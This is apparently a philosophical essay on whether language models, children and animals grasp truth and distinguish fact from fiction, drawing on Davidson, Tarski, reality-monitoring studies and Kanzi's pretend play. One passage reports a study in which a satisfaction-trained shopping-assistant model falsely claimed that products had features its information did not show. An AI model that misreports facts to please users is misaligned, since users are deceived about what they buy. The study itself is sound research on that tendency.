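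Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" in a way that doesn't require a mind. A system does it when it responds to a request for facts without having assessed whether its answer is true or false. Stories that a user has asked for don't count. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, an event she had never heard of. ChatGPT described him emerging soaked, with a good-natured smile. When she asked again in November, it replied that there was no record of such an incident, though other users could still get it to invent one.

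On Fisher's definition, a model stops bullshitting if it checks its answers against outside sources, as assistants that search the web often do. This holds even if the sources are bad and the answers are false, just as a person who repeats a mistake from a bad newspaper isn't bullshitting. Fisher assumes that a model assesses nothing when it generates text freely, but this is less clear if truth signals in its activations affect which answer it gives. Even a model that checks its answers may lack the concept of truth, because a simple program that compared every answer with a database wouldn't be bullshitting on Fisher's definition either.

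Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference. Their Bullshit Index compares *p*, the probability that a model gives to a statement being true, with *y*, which is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose three speakers give the same probabilities to four statements but make different claims about them:

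| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.1 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest speaker | "true" | "true" | "false" | "false" | 0.01 |
| Liar | "false" | "false" | "true" | "true" | 0.01 |
| Indifferent speaker | "true" | "false" | "false" | "true" | 1 |

A liar scores as low as an honest speaker because his claims also depend on what he believes. The index can't score a speaker who calls everything true, because the correlation is then undefined, even though such a speaker would obviously be indifferent to the truth.

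Liang and colleagues studied two small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Each model acted as a shopping assistant for a user who wanted a product with a certain feature. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

| What the model's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
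| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training also raised the Bullshit Index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the model's tendency to report the truth more than its ability to tell what was true.

They measured belief by the probabilities the model gave to answers in a multiple-choice question, so the index compares two kinds of answer. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's strength of belief in a similar way, as the probability that it assents when asked whether something is so, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. If assent has a probability of 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive answers the rest, the strength of belief is 0.75. They warn that this method won't work for models that can lie.

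*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings makes models indifferent to truth by design, because it rewards qualities such as fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which requires a claim to be true. The shopping experiment shows that training can have this effect, but raters can also reward accuracy. The experiment is more useful as a test of Dummett's idea. Before the training, the model's claims matched its information fairly closely, and rewarding it for pleasing the user made them match less closely. So how far truth guides a model's assertions depends on how developers train it.

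### An argument from respect

Almotahari argues that truth can't guide a current model's assertions in the way the concept requires. The argument begins with Paul Grice's view of conversation as a joint project in which speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

1. A cooperative speaker must have *discursive respect* for her hearer. This means that she is disposed to give his goal in the conversation proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly.
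2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To make an assertion, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best assertions do.
5. This requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day models can't make assertions.
7. Anyone who has the concept of truth for English sentences knows how to regulate her assertions so that they achieve their aim.

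Almotahari then connects step 7 to the earlier steps by arguing that the aim of assertion is to get things right for the hearer, and that being disposed to do this is a form of discursive respect. Since models are incapable of discursive respect, Almotahari concludes that they don't know how to regulate assertions and don't understand what it is for an English sentence to be true.

Steps 4 to 6 use "assertion" in the narrow sense of giving someone your word. People can learn things from a model without its doing this, as they learn the time from a reliable clock. Step 7 comes from Dummett's comparison with chess. Almotahari also considers the objection that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it, like a violinist with an injured hand. The violinist only needs the injury to heal, whereas a model would need something it has never had.

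The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Almotahari defends by appealing to fairness. If you walk away while someone is talking to you, you owe them an explanation or an apology. Their respect for you helps the conversation succeed, so it would be unfair to take advantage of it and give none back. But if you close a browser tab while a chatbot is answering, you owe it nothing. If the chatbot had discursive respect for you, you would owe it the same in return, so it must not have any. Almotahari suggests that we owe models no such respect because they can't be made to feel small, and so aren't vulnerable in the right way.

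The best reply is that this argument confuses how a speaker treats others with what others owe her. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to weigh the hearer's goal and act on it. A system could have that disposition and still be impossible to harm, in which case we would owe it nothing for a reason unrelated to how it treats us. Suppose a woman whom no snub can hurt gives a lost stranger careful directions and doesn't mind when he walks off halfway through. Her invulnerability doesn't make her directions less cooperative or show that she fails to understand truth. Almotahari could insist that real discursive respect must create a claim to be respected in return, but that would make moral standing part of the definition, and it is unclear why anyone would need moral standing to understand truth.

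Almotahari also argues for step 2 more directly, saying that models learn to produce plausible text without regard to whether it is correct. This describes pre-training, but it is less accurate for assistants whose developers reward correct answers.

The step from lacking respect to lacking the concept of truth is also weak. Almotahari claims that an academic department head with no professional respect for colleagues doesn't know how to achieve the department's aims. But a cynical head might know how and not bother. Con artists are a clearer case, because someone incapable of respecting anybody can still be an expert liar, and an expert liar has to understand what it is for a sentence to be true and why hearers care.

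Almotahari draws two further conclusions, and the case of young children is a problem for both. The first is that models don't belong to any linguistic community, because members can speak cooperatively with each other and models can't. This would undermine Mandelkern and Linzen's case that models' words refer. But Almotahari also holds that very young children don't converse cooperatively in Grice's sense, and their words still refer.

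The second is a challenge: how can a model know what a sentence means if it doesn't understand what it is for the sentence to be true? But a small child who says "cup empty" understands her words before she has the concept of truth. So models could understand sentences even if they lack that concept.

### Is truth impossible to define?

An older worry is that truth is ineffable, meaning that nobody can put into words what it is. If so, one might doubt that a system trained on words could learn it.

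Gottlob Frege argued in his 1918 essay *Thought* that truth can't be defined. Suppose someone defines a true statement as one that corresponds to reality. To find out whether "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is true, we would have to ask whether it is *true* that this statement corresponds to reality. To answer that, we would already need to understand truth, and Frege thought every other definition would fail in the same way.

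The circle may be harmless, because a person can see on a map that Burundi is south of Rwanda without asking a further question about truth. But even if Frege was right, people can learn a concept that has no definition. They learn "red" from examples, and children learn to use "true" long before anyone defines it for them. If the lack of a definition kept models from having the concept, it would keep people from having it too.

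In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved a more exact result. He held that a definition of truth for a language must imply every sentence of the form "'P' is true if and only if P", where P is a sentence of the language. He showed that the language of arithmetic, in which one can state facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, can't contain such a definition for its own sentences. Here is a rough version of the proof.

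1. Give every sentence a number, and do the same for every formula with a gap, *x*, that a number can fill. Suppose formula 17 is "*x* is even". Filling its gap with its own number gives "17 is even", which is false.
2. Suppose that the language had a formula True(*x*) that held for exactly the numbers of true sentences.
3. One could then write a formula H(*x*) that holds for a number exactly when filling the gap in the formula with that number, using the number itself, gives a sentence that is not true. H holds for 17, for example. Arithmetic can express this because filling a gap is a mechanical operation.
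4. H has a number too. Call it *h*, and fill the gap in H with *h* to get the sentence H(*h*).
5. H(*h*) is true exactly when filling the gap in formula *h* with *h* gives a sentence that is not true. But that sentence is H(*h*) itself, so it is true exactly when it is not true. This is impossible, so the language has no formula True(*x*).

Tarski's theorem limits what one can define about a language within that language. Tarski showed how to define truth for arithmetic in a richer language. The theorem also doesn't apply to learning from examples, which requires no definition.

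It does mean that no program can correctly sort every sentence of arithmetic into true and false, because we can describe in arithmetic how any program works, and a description of such a program would supply the missing formula. So no language model will be right about all of arithmetic. But a model can still be right about Burundi, and can still solve a great many problems in arithmetic.

People have no known method for sorting every sentence of arithmetic into true and false either. English speakers also apply the word "true" to sentences of English, which leads to the same kind of contradiction with "This sentence is not true". They find that sentence puzzling, but they still have the concept of truth.

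## Are these distinctions found only in humans?

If truth and falsehood existed only for human observers, a dog that barked at the wrong tree would be mistaken only according to the people watching it. The philosopher Donald Davidson came close to accepting this about dogs, but not because they aren't human.

### Davidson's argument

In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves up a maple at the last moment, and the dog barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought an observer could rightly say the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks what exactly the dog believes. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but it is hard to make sense of asking whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Even thinking of the oak as a tree would require many general beliefs, such as that trees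 grow and need water.

Davidson grants that these doubts suggest only that there can't be *much* thought without language. His main argument goes further:

1. A creature that has any thoughts, including hopes and desires, must have beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of belief, and so grasp that beliefs can be mistaken.
3. To grasp this, it must have the concept of objective truth, the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone believes.
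4. Only a creature that communicates with others in language has that concept.
5. So only creatures with language have thoughts.

Davidson supports step 2 with an example about surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, he must notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, which requires a belief about a belief. Simply ceasing to believe the coin is there would not be enough. Davidson thinks any creature with enough beliefs to have thoughts at all must be able to be surprised in this way.

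For step 4, Davidson offers an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could tell in which direction an object lay, but often couldn't tell how far away it was without a second vantage point. Two creatures that respond to the same object and talk about it give each other a similar second vantage point, and Davidson thinks this is where the idea of an objective world comes from. He admits that he doesn't know how to show that this is the only way to get it.

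Davidson's argument ties truth to communication, not to being human. He believed that only people have language, but he put this in a footnote and declined to take a position on apes, dolphins or computers.

### Objections from infants and animals

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, objects first to Davidson's method. Davidson would apply radical interpretation even to a person who never spoke, inferring her beliefs from her actions, so he needs a separate reason to ignore the behaviour of animals. He answers that a useful explanation can still be false. An ignorant observer might say that a heat-seeking missile follows its path because it wants to destroy an aeroplane, when the desire really belongs to the people who built it. But Davidson concedes that we often have no better explanation of animals' behaviour than beliefs and desires, which makes the missile a poor comparison.

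Roskies also argues that "concept of belief" has several meanings, and that under each one the evidence contradicts one of Davidson's premises. In the most demanding sense, having the concept means understanding that someone else can believe something false. Psychologists test this by having a child watch a doll hide a marble, then moving the marble while the doll is away. Most three-year-olds expect the doll to look where the marble is now. If belief required this understanding, these children would have no beliefs even though they can talk, so step 2 looks false.

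In the least demanding sense, having the concept only requires a grasp of a world that doesn't depend on oneself. Infants a few months old look longer when a solid object seems to pass through another, which suggests that they have this grasp before they have language. If so, step 4 looks false. Davidson could reply that the infants are startled rather than surprised, because they can look longer without thinking that an earlier belief was wrong.

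That reply is harder to apply to an experiment that Robert Hampton reported in 2001. He showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test. They got a peanut for a right answer, or a less tasty pellet for skipping the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They apparently had some information about whether they remembered the picture, and used it to avoid mistakes. A monkey might do this by reacting to a faint memory, without thinking of the memory as possibly false. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Davidson, but it does show that an animal without language can act on how likely it is to be wrong.

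### What Davidson required of a machine

In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) imagines a robot that finds its own energy, evades enemies and learns. Its errors would be "mistakes only from our point of view", because the robot has no idea of a difference between how things seem and how they are. He says the same of an earthworm that eats poison. This is a more careful version of the claim that a machine's errors exist only for people, and Davidson thought that a machine might one day be an exception.

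His essay *Turing's Test*, in the same collection, explains how. Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objects that typed messages are too little evidence, because sensible answers show that somebody understood the words, but that may have been the programmer. He argues that to find out whether the machine means anything, the interrogator must watch how it responds to things they can both perceive.

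Davidson argues that the machine also needs the right history. Suppose a man has learned the word "dog" only from "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs. When he first sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. A computer that has never had contact with dogs can't mean *dog* by "dog" either. The machine would also have to resemble a person physically in some important ways, but it could be made of different material. If Davidson's best friend turned out to be made of silicon, Davidson would still consider his friend a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of.

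A model trained only on text fails these conditions, but they may be too strict. In *Davidson on Turing*, Kuczynski accepts that some concepts require causal contact with their objects, but denies that all thought does. Thinking about the number seven plausibly doesn't, since nobody has had causal contact with it.

### Did I see it or imagine it?

People sometimes have trouble telling whether a memory comes from something they perceived or something they imagined. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term *reality monitoring* for the way people make this judgment. For example, someone on her way to work may wonder whether she locked the door or only thought about locking it.

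According to *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, Johnson and colleagues proposed that memories aren't labelled with their source, so people have to infer it. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, such as how cold a key felt, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. *Visual Imagery and False Memory for Pictures* (Stephan-Otto, Siddi and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical experiment, in which 26 people saw 45 words for common objects and 45 pictures of other objects, then were asked which objects they had seen as pictures. A person who formed a vivid image on reading "umbrella" may later remember seeing a picture of one.

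The same confusion can happen while someone is looking. In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall and secretly projected faint pictures of those objects onto the same spot. All of them mistook the pictures for products of their own imagination. Later researchers struggled to replicate this result, because people who suspect a real picture might appear start looking for it.

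Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided the problem by testing each person only once. About 270 people looked at flickering noise on a screen and imagined stripes tilted at a given angle. On the last trial, without warning, real stripes slowly appeared until they were just visible. The participants then said whether they had seen real stripes or only imagined them.

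When the real stripes tilted the same way as the imagined ones, 41% of participants judged them real, compared with 25% when they tilted the other way, so most people in both groups were wrong. In the matching group, those who said "real" also rated their own imagery as more vivid than did those who said "imagined" (averages of 3.12 and 2.16). If people attributed what they saw to their own imagination, as Perky's results suggest, participants should have judged matching stripes real less often, and those who said "real" should have reported less vivid imagery.

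Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain adds the signals from imagination and perception and treats the total as real if it passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, and the imagined stripes and the faint real ones each contribute 3. Either signal alone is too weak to seem real, but together they reach 6 and do. If so, vivid enough imagery should seem real even when nothing is there. In a second experiment, 339 people were shown no real stripes, and those who wrongly said "real" had again reported more vivid imagery than the others (2.80 against 2.29).

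People also seem to have little insight into these errors. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked participants in a similar task how confident they were, and found that their ratings did not separate what was imagined from what was real.

### One system for seeing and imagining

Brain scans suggest that this adding takes place in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area near the temples. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Dijkstra and colleagues found that activity there reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception, and that changes in this activity predicted when a participant would confuse the two. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that another area, the anterior insula, seems to turn this signal into a yes-or-no judgment. The evidence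 is still correlational, because the researchers have not yet shown that stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more or less real.

Recordings from single brain cells support the same conclusion. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) describes Wadia and colleagues' finding that many cells tuned to particular objects responded similarly when people saw an object and when they imagined it.

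*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) argues that separate brain systems for seeing and imagining would be wasteful, even though a brain built that way would never mix the two up. To imagine whether a couch will fit through a door, you need everything your visual system has learned about how objects look when they turn, and a separate system would have to copy all of it. Reusing the visual system avoids this duplication, but then the brain needs some way to tell whether it is seeing the couch or imagining it.

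No single clue is enough to tell imagination from perception. Imagery is usually less detailed than perception, but not always. People usually control what they imagine, but some images arise involuntarily, and people also control what they attend to when they look. Dijkstra and colleagues therefore expect the brain to weigh several clues. If they are right, people distinguish the real from the imagined by making a fallible judgment about signals that a single system produces.

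### Perception is not the same as fact

Telling perception from imagery concerns where a sensory signal comes from, while telling fact from fiction concerns whether content is true or whether anyone is presenting it as true. A person can do one well and the other badly. A lucid dreamer's experience feels like perception, but she knows that none of it is happening. Someone taken in by a forged memoir sees every word on the page correctly but believes in events that never happened.

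Telling perception from imagination and telling fact from fiction affect each other. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly will probably still not take it for real, because pink elephants don't exist. But a threshold for sensory strength can't separate a novel from a history book, since the print is equally sharp in both. The experiments with stripes are therefore poor evidence about what a text-only model can do, because it has only content to go on and never has to tell perception from imagination.

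### Sincere reports of things that never happened

Confabulation, a clinical condition that some writers compare with the errors of language models, is a failure to sort content. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a 58-year-old woman with brain damage from a burst blood vessel who was convinced she had to feed her baby, who was by then over 30. Patients like her may act on what they say, for example by leaving hospital for a meeting nobody has arranged.

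Schnider and his colleagues showed such patients a series of pictures and asked them to point out any that came up twice. They then showed the same pictures again and asked only for repeats within the second series. The confabulating patients now picked out many pictures that they had seen in the first series but only once so far in the second. Other patients with severe memory loss did not make more of these errors. Schnider proposes that a healthy brain filters out memories irrelevant to the present, and that this filter had failed in the confabulating patients.

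The woman's memory of a baby was probably accurate once, but she could no longer tell that it didn't apply to the present. Nothing suggests that she had lost the concept of truth. So even people who have that concept can fail to distinguish reality from what their minds produce.

### How children separate pretence from fact

Nautilus' *The Ape Who Could Play Make Believe* notes that children pretend by about the age of two. Alan Leslie, whose tea-party experiment showed that children reason in an orderly way within a pretence, asked in 1987 why pretending doesn't confuse them. A child who sees her mother talk into a banana could easily conclude that some bananas are telephones. Leslie proposed that the child's mind stores "it is a telephone" in something like quotation marks, separate from what she believes about bananas, and links it to the attitude of pretending.

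Leslie thought this required an early understanding of pretending as a state of mind. Angeline Lillard's experiments in the 1990s cast doubt on that. She told children about a troll who hopped like a certain animal but knew nothing about it, and most four-year-olds said he was pretending to be that animal. They seem to have thought of pretending as a way of acting. If so, children keep pretence separate from belief for years before they understand what either is, which is hard to reconcile with Davidson's view that belief requires the concept of belief.

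Henry Wellman and David Estes found that three-year-olds know that a boy who has a biscuit can touch it, while a boy who is only thinking of one can't. But children don't always keep to this distinction. Paul Harris and colleagues asked four- and six-year-olds to imagine a creature in a box that the children had agreed was empty. When the experimenter left the room, some of the children checked the box.

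To decide whether a story is true, children rely heavily on what adults have told them. Kathleen Corriveau and colleagues read five- and six-year-olds stories that included miracles like those in the Bible. Children with a religious upbringing tended to say that the main character was a real person, while children without one tended to say the character was made up. Both groups sorted stories into fact and fiction, but they had learned from other people which stories belong in each category.

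### Imagined routes and imaginary juice

Some animals can at least represent what isn't in front of them. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when it is in particular places, so researchers can work out its location from their activity. In 2023 Chongxi Lai, Albert Lee and colleagues put rats on a treadmill in a virtual arena and trained a program to do this. They then disconnected the treadmill, so that a rat could reach its goal only by producing the pattern of activity for places on the way there, and the rats did so. In another task, the rats stayed where they were and used the same kind of activity to move an object to a goal and hold it there for several seconds.

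The rats could therefore call up a place they were not in, which is a large part of what people do when they imagine a route. The experiment doesn't show what attitude the rats took to that place. A rat might activate the pattern for a distant corner without pretending to be there, just as a person can remember a street without pretending to stand in it.

The best evidence of pretence in an animal comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with lexigrams, symbols that stand for words. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (2026), Bastos and Krupenye adapted the pretend tea parties that psychologists had used with children. *A Bonobo Tracks Imaginary Juice* describes how a researcher pretended to pour juice from an empty pitcher into two empty cups, then pretended to pour one of the cups back into the pitcher. When asked where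 the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the other cup.

An ape that avoided the last cup to move would make the same choice, and so would an ape that thought the juice was real. The second possibility matters more here, because it would mean Kanzi was mistaken rather than imagining. But in one of their three experiments, Bastos and Krupenye found that Kanzi distinguished pretend juice from real juice. They conclude that he could represent objects in a way that was "decoupled from reality", much as Leslie proposed for children.

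In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, Harris, who was not involved in the study, said that comparing Kanzi with a two-year-old would be a big leap. Kanzi followed a pretence that people had set up, whereas two-year-olds routinely start their own, for instance by pretending to drink from empty cups.

The study also can't settle the dispute with Davidson, because Kanzi had spent his life among people and learned to exchange symbols with them. A defender of Davidson could say that this communication gave him the ability. Kanzi died in March 2025, and according to Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026), researchers hope to test apes without his upbringing or language training. If those apes also keep track of juice that isn't there, but go for the real juice when they are thirsty, it will be hard to maintain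 that a creature needs language to distinguish what it imagines from what it takes to be real.
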